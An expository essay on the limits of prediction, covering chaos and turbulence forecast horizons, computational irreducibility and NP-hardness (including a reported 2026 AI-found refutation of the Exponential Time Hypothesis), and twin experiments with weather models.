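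For three-dimensional turbulence, the standard value of p is 5/3. That gives r = 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, so each halving of scale adds 0.63 times as much as the previous one. The total is 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7 times the first term. If the first term were seven days, perfect knowledge of every eddy down to the tiniest would bring the total to 19 days. (Palmer uses a rounder r of one half, which gives 14 days. Neither figure is an estimate of the real atmosphere's horizon.)

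When p is exactly 3, r equals 1, so every halving adds the same amount and there is no limit. The returns are logarithmic again, as with the pinball.

Durran and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated thunderstorms. Cutting the initial moisture errors to a fifth extended the forecast by 50 minutes, and a second fivefold cut added only 20 more. In a simple chaotic system, the two gains would have been equal.

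### Where the simple formula stops working

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, connect the two kinds of horizon by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error. They used a shell model, which replaces a fluid with a chain of a few dozen numbers, each standing for eddies half the size of the one before. Very small errors grew exponentially. For larger errors, the growth rate was inversely proportional to the square of the error's size, which made the horizon proportional to Δ² − δ². The table compares how much each halving of the starting error extends the horizon.

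| Starting error, as a share of the tolerated error | Simple chaos: horizon in doubling times | Turbulence: share of the longest possible horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 94% |
| 1/8 | 3 | 98% |
| 1/16 | 4 | 99.6% |

In principle, a forecaster could escape the limit by making the starting error smaller than the speed of the tiniest eddies, which viscosity smooths away. An error that small grows exponentially again. With a wind of 10 metres per second and turbulence that starts at a scale of one kilometre, these eddies are less than a millimetre across and move at roughly 6 cm per second. By the formula of Valadão and colleagues, each extra 100 seconds of forecast would require a starting error about 10^13,700 times smaller, which the random motion of air molecules makes impossible.

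### What this means for computing power

The following calculation is only an illustration. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes gives eight times as many, and the time step usually has to halve as well, so the model needs sixteen times as much compute. Compute therefore grows as the fourth power of resolution.

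With p = 5/3, the part of the sum that the model still misses shrinks as resolution^(−2/3). Since resolution is proportional to compute^(1/4), the gap to the horizon shrinks as compute^(−1/6). A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about a third of the gap, and halving the gap takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. The table assumes that the limit is 15 days and that the model starts at 10 days.

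| Compute, as a multiple of the start | Useful forecast, in days | Gap to the limit, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 64 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 4,096 | 13.75 | 1.25 |
| 262,144 | 14.4 | 0.6 |

This is the first section's power law with a floor, applied to forecast length instead of forecast score. The exponent depends on the assumptions. If the modellers refined only the horizontal grid and the time step, the compute needed would grow as the cube of resolution, and halving the gap would take about 23 times as much compute.

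To halve the gap, the boxes must become 2.8 times smaller in each direction, and the observations must become finer to match. That takes about eight times as many observing points across the map, or 23 times as many if they have to fill the air in three dimensions. Palmer notes that observations are typically a few tens of kilometres apart, so errors at a scale of a few kilometres are already almost as large as they can be when the forecast begins. Smaller boxes without finer observations can't bring the full gain in the table, but they can still help, because mountains and large weather systems create some of the small-scale detail.

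### The dispute over the real butterfly effect

In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) use the title phrase for Lorenz's absolute limit, to distinguish it from ordinary exponential chaos. They argue that Lorenz meant the absolute limit when he talked about butterflies.

In *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer's later article, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) object that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas. A flap is so small, they say, that molecular friction would turn its energy into heat before it could spread.

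In the shell model, Valadão and colleagues introduced tiny disturbances at scales where viscosity dominates. On average, these disturbances at first shrank, often by several orders of magnitude, and then grew exponentially. This suggests that a literal butterfly could affect the weather in theory. But the disturbance from its wings may shrink until it is indistinguishable from the random motion of molecules, which would disturb the large eddies anyway. The prediction horizon can therefore be finite even if Pielke and colleagues are right about butterflies.

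Palmer acknowledged in 2024 that no one knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have a finite prediction horizon. For two-dimensional flow, known results indicate that a small enough starting error would allow a skilful forecast indefinitely far ahead. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, reconcile these results with Lorenz's. They find that the horizon has no finite limit when p is greater than 3, but is finite when p is less than 3 unless the model resolves the scales where viscosity smooths the flow, which is practically impossible.

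The value of p is therefore crucial, and Lorenz's choice is open to criticism. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Lorenz emphasised results for p = 5/3 even for large weather systems, where theory and observation both favour 3. The finite sum is more convincing for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres. Lorenz's model also left out thunderstorms and the main process that creates cyclones. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two-dimensional flow the interaction of many eddies can even make large-scale motion more predictable.

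Even the famous two-week limit is only loosely connected to this theory. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces the figure to a 1960s weather model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) also warned that the theory guarantees an eventual loss of predictability but doesn't determine how fast it happens.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) raised a more practical objection after studying two winter storms. They concluded that errors in large-scale patterns may often limit forecasts before errors in the smallest eddies have time to spread to larger scales. Large-scale air movements are stronger, so a 10% error in winds at scales of 200 to 400 km is about as big as a 50% error at 2 to 4 km. The large-scale error also spreads quickly to smaller scales and then back up, as if it had started there. Better large-scale measurements may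 therefore be a better use of resources than tracking every small eddy.

The missing proof matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because nobody will ever reduce the starting error to nearly zero. For errors of a realistic size, the theory, the shell models and the storm simulations all show shrinking gains from more precision. The evidence for any particular limit in days is much weaker.

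### Randomness from almost nothing

Physicists call the extreme form of Lorenz's idea spontaneous stochasticity. In ordinary chaos, reducing the starting error always reduces the error at a given later time, but with spontaneous stochasticity the later error stays large however small the starting error becomes.

Two equations show the difference. If a separation x grows at a rate equal to x, it follows x = x₀eᵗ. A starting separation of 10⁻⁶ becomes 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ after one unit of time, and making the start a million times smaller makes the result a million times smaller. If x instead grows at the rate x^(1/3), roughly as the distance between two particles does in turbulence, the solution is

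x = (x₀^(2/3) + 2t/3)^(3/2)

Under the second equation, starting separations of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² both grow to 0.54 after one unit of time, so the later separation no longer depends on the size of the initial error. *A Renormalization Group Approach to Spontaneous Stochasticity* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary chaos, which magnifies the initial error but never "forgets" it.

Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, found that the random motion of molecules could set this off in a shell model of turbulence with values typical of air near the ground. By their formula, molecular noise would make an eddy one metre across unpredictable in about ten seconds, and one a kilometre across in about 17 minutes. For eddies larger than about 10 cm, these times hardly depended on the strength of the noise.

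Shell models are simplifications of real fluids, though, and simulations of the full equations with molecular noise can't yet reach atmospheric conditions. *Beyond chaos* (Eyink and Goldenfeld, 2025) reviews the other evidence. Mathematicians have proved spontaneous stochasticity in several simplified models, and simulations show it in more realistic flows. *From the butterfly effect to intrinsic randomness* (2020) examines one of these flows, the unstable boundary between two streams of fluid. Laboratory experiments are inconclusive because it is difficult to track enough initially close particles for long enough.

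There is also some evidence from machine learning. In *Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling* (2026), Guan, Hu and colleagues (a different group from the weather forecasters) trained neural networks to predict the drag on a cylinder in a chaotic flow from three pressure sensors on its surface. They report that the share of the variation in drag the networks could predict fell exponentially with lead time. To find out why, they ran pairs of detailed simulations that started almost identically. Tiny differences between the simulations grew exponentially at first. Once the differences were large enough, their energy grew linearly as they spread to larger eddies. A difference as large as a network's typical error skipped the exponential stage.

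The team concludes that no algorithm could break this ceiling. The simulations support their explanation of why accuracy falls, but they measured the ceiling for forecasts from a few surface sensors. A forecaster who knew the whole flow very precisely would have some extra time before the errors became large.

AI models can also fail to reproduce the effect. Palmer describes a test in which researchers made the starting errors 1,000 times smaller. In a physics-based weather model these errors grew rapidly, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but in the AI model Pangu they did not. Using Pangu to measure the prediction horizon would therefore overestimate it. Newer systems do better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) found that errors spread to larger scales in all four models it tested, although one of them, NeuralGCM-ENS, got the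 smallest scales wrong.

### What stays predictable

Chaos destroys detailed forecasts but often leaves averages and probabilities intact. One example is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Errors double at each step on average, so someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million can follow the sequence for only about 20 steps and can't predict its value at step 1,000.

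Yet from almost any start, the number is above 0.9 about 20% of the time, and its average over 1,000 steps is almost always between 0.47 and 0.53. The best forecast of whether it will be above 0.9 at step 1,000 is a 20% chance, which has an expected Brier score of 0.16. That score is the irreducible error for anyone with this information, and reaching it takes very little computation.

Climate is predictable for a similar reason. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Stockholm on a particular day next January, but we can safely predict that the month will be colder than July, because the difference depends largely on the amount of sunlight. Describing a system by its averages or large-scale features, called coarse-graining, removes much of the detail that chaos makes unpredictable. In the shell model of Bandak and colleagues, individual flows became random, but the probabilities settled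 into the same pattern whatever kind of noise had started the process. Eyink and Goldenfeld conclude that forecasts of such systems should aim to predict probabilities.

Palmer describes how aid agencies now use those probabilities. They choose a threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast chance of a disaster exceeds it. In the past, they usually waited for the disaster to happen.

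Extra computing power has limited value here too. Suppose the available observations imply a 70% chance of a storm, which again means an irreducible error of 0.21. If a perfect model estimated that chance from 50 runs, sampling error would add an average penalty of 0.21/50, or about 0.004. Using 5,000 runs would take a hundred times as much compute and improve the score by only about 0.004. Rare events need more runs, since 50 may not include a single one-in-a-thousand flood. The model may also be wrong, and correcting its biases can bring larger gains.

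### Using sensitivity to steer

A small deliberate push can change the future of a chaotic system, just as a small disturbance can. In the rule above, 0.75 is a fixed point, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but it is unstable because a small deviation from it roughly doubles at each step. Suppose a controller can slightly adjust the multiplier, which is normally 4. The controller waits until the number comes within 0.005 of 0.75, which takes about 140 steps on average. If the number is then 0.755, raising the multiplier to 4.05 for one step brings it back close to 0.75. After that, much smaller adjustments can keep it there, but without them it would soon move away again.

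Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general version of this method in 1990. A chaotic system typically has many unstable repeating patterns. The controller can choose one, wait for the system to come close to it, and then keep the system there with small corrections. This requires good measurements, but the controller only has to predict one step ahead.

Researchers now test similar ideas for extreme weather in control simulation experiments, in which one simulation represents nature and a controller observes it, forecasts it and applies small pushes. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme* (2024) tried this with the Lorenz-96 model, a simple chaotic stand-in for the atmosphere, and found that relatively small, local and occasional pushes greatly reduced the most extreme values. *Regime identification and control of extremes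 in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) makes a similar problem harder by adding seasons and random noise, so the controller has to anticipate shifts into dangerous states. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) applies the approach to a simulated tropical cyclone, changing the water vapour in the lowest layer of air over two days.

More precise measurements extend a forecast of a chaotic system only slightly, but they can greatly reduce the push needed to steer it. The effect of a push grows at the same rate as an error, so an early push can be gentler than a late one. But the push must be at least about as large as the measurement error, or the controller can't tell which way to push. For the pinball, measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only about four bounces to the forecast, but it could let a player steer the ball with a push 1,000 times smaller.

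This rough argument assumes that the controller has a correct model of the system and can push it exactly as intended. Both are much easier in a simulation than in the real atmosphere. Even in the Lorenz-96 experiments, a controller that ran too few forecasts underestimated their uncertainty and misjudged its pushes. A real storm also contains so much energy that even a comparatively tiny push could be far beyond what any aircraft or ship can deliver.

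## Limits from the cost of computation

Forecasts of a pinball or a distant storm fail mainly because nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough. Other forecasts fail even when the forecaster knows the starting state and the rules exactly, because working out the answer takes too long. More compute helps directly with these, but the benefit varies enormously between problems.

### Systems without shortcuts

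Some long calculations have shortcuts. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so adding up the numbers from 1 to a million doesn't take a million additions. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems have no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step or do something that takes about as long. He calls this computational irreducibility.

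Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. From a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks like a series of coin tosses. The direct method takes n² updates to work out the colour of one cell after n steps, so step one million takes a trillion updates. With ten times the compute, the same method can therefore reach only about three times as many steps.

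In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for a proof that finding the nth colour always takes at least about n steps. Nobody had such a proof at the time. Mathematicians have known since 1965 that some calculations have no large shortcut, but proving this for a particular problem of interest is very hard. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes such proofs for general computers as "far beyond current techniques".

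Some chaotic systems have a formula that skips the intermediate steps. In the rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x), writing x as sin²θ turns the next value into sin²(2θ), so the value after 1,000 steps is sin²(2¹⁰⁰⁰θ). The formula is useless to a forecaster who doesn't know θ to about 300 digits. With Rule 30, the forecaster knows the starting state exactly but has no known way to avoid computing every step.

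A system can be easy to describe in outline even when there is no shortcut for predicting its details. Suppose an endless rule 30 row starts with colours from fair coin tosses. Each new colour either matches or reverses that of the left-hand neighbour, so it is black half the time. Applying the same reasoning along the row from right to left shows that the new colours are also independent of each other. At any step, a stretch of 10,000 cells will therefore contain between 4,850 and 5,150 black ones about 99.7% of the time, and a forecaster can work this out without running any steps.

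In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld extended this idea to systems of the same kind as rule 30. They grouped the cells into blocks and found simpler rules for how the blocks change, even in a system that can carry out any computation. Such coarse-graining helps only with questions about the blocks, so it wouldn't help a codebreaker, who needs every digit of the key.

### What NP-hardness means

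Complexity theory studies how the amount of computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that this matters well beyond engineering, because knowing that a computer could eventually solve a problem leaves out most of what we want to know.

The standard hard problem is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition, called a clause, offers at most three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one way of setting the variables is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them.

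P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities are both NP-hard. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

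These classifications concern the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. Before October 2026, the best guaranteed running time for 3-SAT grew as about 1.307ⁿ, according to the problem list *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. The table shows the largest problem that each amount of compute would be guaranteed to solve, ignoring constant factors.

| Steps available | Work grows as n² | Work grows as 1.307ⁿ | Work grows as 2ⁿ |
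|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1 billion | 155 | 60 |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 206 | 80 |
| 10³⁰ | 1,000 trillion | 258 | 100 |

When the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of variables to the largest problem that can be solved, 8.6 with the better algorithm and 3.3 with trying every assignment. The returns are logarithmic, as with the pinball.

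### From hard problems to weak AI

The technologist Ramez Naam used this to argue against rapid self-improvement in AI. He points out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but chemists still find it hard to simulate molecules because the computation required grows so steeply with the size of the molecule. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen quotes and answers this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

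Naam then supposes that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N². A system twice as intelligent as the team that built it does twice as much work in the same time, so it can design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is only about 70% of its own level. If the work grows exponentially with N, the system does even worse.

Gwern lays out the general argument in steps. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or harder, so even the best agent can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Slightly larger cases bring slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term consequences. AI systems, even taken together, would therefore change little.

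The argument's first weakness is that the worst cases can be harder than the cases people meet in practice. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses in planning, computer security and theorem proving. Researchers have also found the shortest route through 85,900 locations.

A worst-case result can be misleading, as random formulas show. In a formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 random clauses of three variables each, every clause rules out one assignment in eight. The expected number of assignments that satisfy every clause is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. A program that answers "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula would almost never be wrong, although proving the answer for a particular formula could still take very long. The difficult random formulas are those with about 4.3 clauses per variable, where either answer is plausible.

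Gwern also argues that an approximate answer is often enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. Closing that gap might take an enormous amount of computation, so returns do diminish, but the difference would hardly matter to a delivery company. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a potentially exponential problem, became far more tractable once AlphaFold 2 could predict structures without simulating all the physics.

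Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and the efficiency of the code. Gwern notes that these can differ by several orders of magnitude and might let one agent handle problems twice or even ten times as large as another's. Faster hardware and code help a lot in the first column of the table, where a millionfold speed-up allows problems 1,000 times larger, but much less in the other columns. At 1.307ⁿ, a millionfold speed-up adds only 52 variables, and going from 100 variables to 200 takes about 400 billion times as much compute.

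An agent can often choose a different problem instead. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but it can manage well once there are barcodes on the floor. Gwern cites the mathematician John von Neumann's maxim that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Steering a chaotic system with small pushes applies the same idea.

Finally, Gwern argues that a small advantage on a task can bring a very large reward. Small advantages can compound, but a single task can also have a threshold that a small advantage is enough to cross. For example, an old encryption standard used keys of 56 binary digits. A codebreaker who could try all 2⁵⁶ keys would read every message, while one who could try only 2⁵⁰, enough to search every key just six digits shorter, would have a 1.6% chance of reading any particular message.

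Gwern concludes that any one of these objections destroys the argument. That is fair if the argument is meant to prove that AI can't have large effects, since each step relies on the one before. But the objections don't show that returns are good in any particular field. We also can't determine from complexity classes whether the problems in AI research are easy on average or have good approximate solutions.

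### Problems that are hard in practice

Complexity theorists can reply that some problems are as hard as they look. Cryptographers need codes that are hard to break for almost every key, so they look for problems whose typical cases are hard. Some of their codes have been in use for decades, and no one has published a practical way to break them.

Finding an approximate solution can be hard too. If every clause in a 3-SAT formula has three different variables, setting each variable to true or false at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

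Chaotic prediction is hard in practice for different reasons. The computation needed to simulate the atmosphere grows only as the fourth power of the resolution, which counts as tractable in complexity theory. But going from boxes 10 km wide to boxes 1 mm wide, still too coarse for the smallest eddies, would take 10²⁸ times as much compute, and nobody could measure the starting state of all those boxes.

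In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can, in principle, imitate a general-purpose computer. Some questions about its distant future are therefore undecidable, which means no program can answer them correctly in every case, even with perfect knowledge of the particle's starting state. But the particle moves under specially designed forces, so the result doesn't show that questions about real weather are undecidable.

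A fast method for solving NP problems would still help forecasters. *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem* (cplxphil, 2009), an internet discussion post, quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow as predicting that if P equalled NP, learning from data would become easy and forecasts of weather and earthquakes would be much better. For example, a computer could find the smallest program that fits the past data, or the starting state that best fits today's observations. Both would be valuable, especially where people have a lot of data and poor models. But neither would make the measurements more precise, so the limits from chaos would remain.

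### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many results about hard problems rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially at some minimum rate. Under ETH, researchers might lower the base of that growth from 1.307 to 1.2 or 1.1, but they could never get it arbitrarily close to 1. The strong version (SETH) holds that the best possible base approaches 2 as the permitted clause length increases.

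The evidence for both was mainly that nobody had found a faster algorithm. Beame (2024) observed in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that after more than 50 years of effort, the best algorithms for such problems "barely improve on brute force".

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both hypotheses. OpenAI released its proof on October 26, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered it on their blog two days later in a post called *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's paper has the title *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

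2^(c × n log log n / √(log n))

where c is a constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves c log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed exponential rate is a minimum. The same holds for clauses of any fixed length, which is why the strong version fell too.

Most of the saving comes from a step that the algorithm applies recursively. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's algorithm first turns the 3-SAT formula into a network in which every node connects to every other. It then rewrites the network as a sum of simpler networks, merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each additional level squares the number of nodes the method can handle, which doubles the logarithm of that number, and divides the exponent per unit of input by about √2. After j levels, the logarithm has grown by a factor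 of 2ʲ and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of about √(2ʲ), which produces the √(log n) in the running-time formula.

### What the new algorithm means for a practical formula

For a formula with 1,000 variables, the older guarantee of 1.307ⁿ comes to about 10¹¹⁶ steps, far beyond any computer. The new running time is no better at this size. Even if c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent would be 1,000 × 3.32/3.16, or about 1,050, so the running time would exceed the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needed to try every assignment. With c = 1, the new formula would beat the older guarantee only above about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

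The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's original algorithm gains an advantage on general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, and lowers this to 2^(8.6 billion) with an improved version. The improved version gains an advantage at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses when counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable version would require a new idea.

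Graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure, is a similar case. László Babai found an algorithm with a much better worst case, but *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), a blog post, reports that he stressed it could not compete with existing programs, which almost always solve the problem very well. Interviewed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo likewise expected the ETH result to have no immediate consequences for almost anyone. Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, thought the result could eventually lead to much more efficient computing in many areas.

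### Which hardness arguments lost support

The refutation removed the basis for many claims that known algorithms are close to the best possible. For example, ETH implied that the work of finding a clique, a group of k people among n who all know each other, must grow roughly as n to a power proportional to k. SETH implied that certain matching problems can't be solved much faster than by comparing every pair of items. Chukhin notes that these claims could still be true even though the hypotheses are false, and that the new algorithms aren't known to speed up either problem.

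They also don't obviously help with problems whose solution has to form a single connected network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the natural way of writing such a problem as a 3-SAT formula needs about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time grows faster than n, so the saving disappears.

Many of the old results still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out exponents that grow as any fixed power of n below 1. This hypothesis is still plausible because the new exponent, though smaller than n, eventually exceeds every such power. For finding the shortest tour of n points on a flat map, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n^0.5, and the replacement still rules out n^0.49.

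The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, so these finer distinctions are harder to preserve. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of them from a different assumption about cliques. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) is more cautious. It treats many questions about whether known algorithms are optimal as open again, and even the weaker replacement for ETH as open to debate.

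In the same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams disproved a third popular hypothesis. It held that the work needed to solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, must grow essentially as n². They reduced the exponent to 1.9992, which saves about 1% of the work for a million numbers if the constant factors are equal.

The new algorithms also apply beyond 3-SAT. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that if a calculation would finish in t steps when all its guesses were lucky, a computer can get the same answer without luck in time 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than t. This gives no saving when a few guesses need a lot of checking, as in the search for a small clique, because t counts the checking as well as the guessing.

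The practical limits that matter to the argument about AI are almost unchanged. P versus NP remains open, and anyone who wants guaranteed answers to large 3-SAT problems still faces steeply diminishing returns. But the refutation makes it harder to infer a permanent limit from decades of failed attempts. Here, compute let AI systems find a new algorithm instead of only running an old one for longer.

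### Noise to one observer, structure to another

As with the pseudorandom generator in the first section, a forecaster who runs out of time may not be able to tell a hard calculation from true randomness. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes the time limit into account. They consider every program P that runs within the limit and assigns a probability to each possible set of data X. The best program is the one that makes the following total as small as possible:

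(length of P) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

The first term is the program's length in bits (binary digits). The second is the number of extra bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can extract, and the second time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks like noise.

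Suppose, for example, that the data are 1,001 successive rows of Rule 30 on a ring of 1,000 cells. An observer who can't compare one row with the next needs about one bit per cell to describe the data, or about a million bits in total, and nearly all of them count as noise. An observer who can apply the rule needs only a short program and 1,000 bits for the first row.

Now suppose the data include only every thousandth row. Computing each included row from the previous one takes a million updates. An observer who can perform that many still needs only the short program and the first row. But the rows look like noise again to an observer who can perform only a few thousand, unless somebody finds a shortcut.

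An observer with less compute may also need a longer model. With unlimited compute and perfect measurements, a forecaster could work from the basic laws of physics alone. A forecaster with less compute has to learn about fronts, cyclones and typical storm tracks as well. These patterns follow from the basic laws, so they add no information in the classical sense, but they are very useful to someone who can't do the full calculation.

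This also helps explain why AI systems can learn from data that a computer generated by fixed rules, such as games that a chess program played against itself. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices can learn reusable patterns from them, but if it had the simulator's code from the start, the prices might contain almost no further structure to learn.

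## Controlled experiments with weather models

Meteorologists use simulations to test how a small change affects the weather, because they can't rerun the real weather. In a twin experiment, they run the same model twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the two forecasts take to diverge. Once the forecasts differ as much as two randomly chosen weather maps for that time of year, knowing the starting state no longer helps predict the weather.

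Both runs follow the same rules, so the small change at the start causes the whole difference between them. The experiment therefore measures the prediction horizon of the model's simulated weather. The result applies to the real atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in nature.

### Cutting the starting error to a tenth

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used ECMWF's main forecasting model, which then had grid boxes about 9 km wide. They made ten 20-day forecasts from each of six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by about as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere. The team then cut those differences to a tenth and ran the forecasts again.

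The forecasts for the middle latitudes diverged completely in 10 to 12 days with realistic differences, and in 14 to 15 days with the smaller differences. Features less than 200 km across became unpredictable within three days, and those less than 1,000 km across within ten. Fuqing Zhang, who led the study, said in Penn State's *Predictability limit* that the team believed it had found the ultimate limit for predicting day-to-day weather, about two weeks on average.

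The team fitted the growth of the error with a simple formula:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its maximum, and α is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems. The constant β represents errors that spread up from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. The last factor stops the growth when the error reaches its maximum. A small error would grow exponentially if β were zero, as in simple chaos, but a positive β makes the error start growing at once even if the forecast begins with almost none.

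Values of α = 0.7 and β = 0.0006 per day, chosen here for illustration, roughly reproduce the experiment if today's starting error has 1% of the maximum energy. The table shows what each further tenfold cut in the starting error would add to the forecast.

| Starting error compared with today's | Time gained by the latest cut | Gain if β were zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3.5 days | 6.6 days |
| 1/100 | 4 hours | 6.6 days |
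| 1/1,000 | 2 minutes | 6.6 days |

Zhang and colleagues also expected further cuts to add only hours or minutes. But their experiment covered only the first row, and the other rows depend on the formula still holding for much smaller errors.

Today's forecasts are still some way from this limit. The team estimates that reducing the starting error by 20% would add a day of useful forecast, and halving it would add two.

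### How far other models agree

Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of ten-day forecasts with a more detailed American model, with boxes 3 km wide. Errors grew at a similar rate in that model. Judt (2018), in *Insights into atmospheric predictability through global convection-permitting model simulations*, ran a separate twin experiment and estimated an average predictability limit of two to three weeks. Early error growth resembled that of turbulence with p = 5/3, the case in which Lorenz's theory gives a finite horizon. From day 2 to day 13 it looked more like that of turbulence with p = 3.

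A follow-up, *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020), found a longer horizon of more than 20 days in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, put the corresponding figure for the middle latitudes at 17 days. They also cite a limit of about 23 days for ensemble forecasts, which average out some of the random error. The slight skill of contest forecasts in weeks three and four is therefore compatible with a two-week limit on predicting the weather at a particular moment.

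These experiments still depend on the models. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, raised the problem of model error in a published comment. Sun (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that model error has no bearing on the intrinsic limit, which is by definition the limit for a perfect model. That is true, but the experimenters had to use imperfect models to estimate the limit. If real thunderstorms disturb large weather systems less than simulated ones do, the true horizon is longer than estimated. Zhang and colleagues thought it was more likely to be shorter, because more detailed models usually show faster error growth.

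### A month of skill with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states from which a forecast would stay close to the weather that actually followed, rather than measuring how fast forecasts diverge.

They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Their version had boxes one degree wide, or about 110 km at the equator, so the results concern only large weather systems. For the actual weather they used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The tuning went as follows:

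1. They took the ERA5 state for the start date and had GraphCast forecast the next two days.
2. They compared the forecast with ERA5 at every six-hour step and calculated the total error.
3. They worked backwards through the network to find how a small change in each starting value would affect that error, and moved every value slightly in the direction that reduced it. This is gradient descent, the method that developers also use to train neural networks.
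4. They repeated this up to 100 times, then extended the forecast by three days and started again from the improved state.

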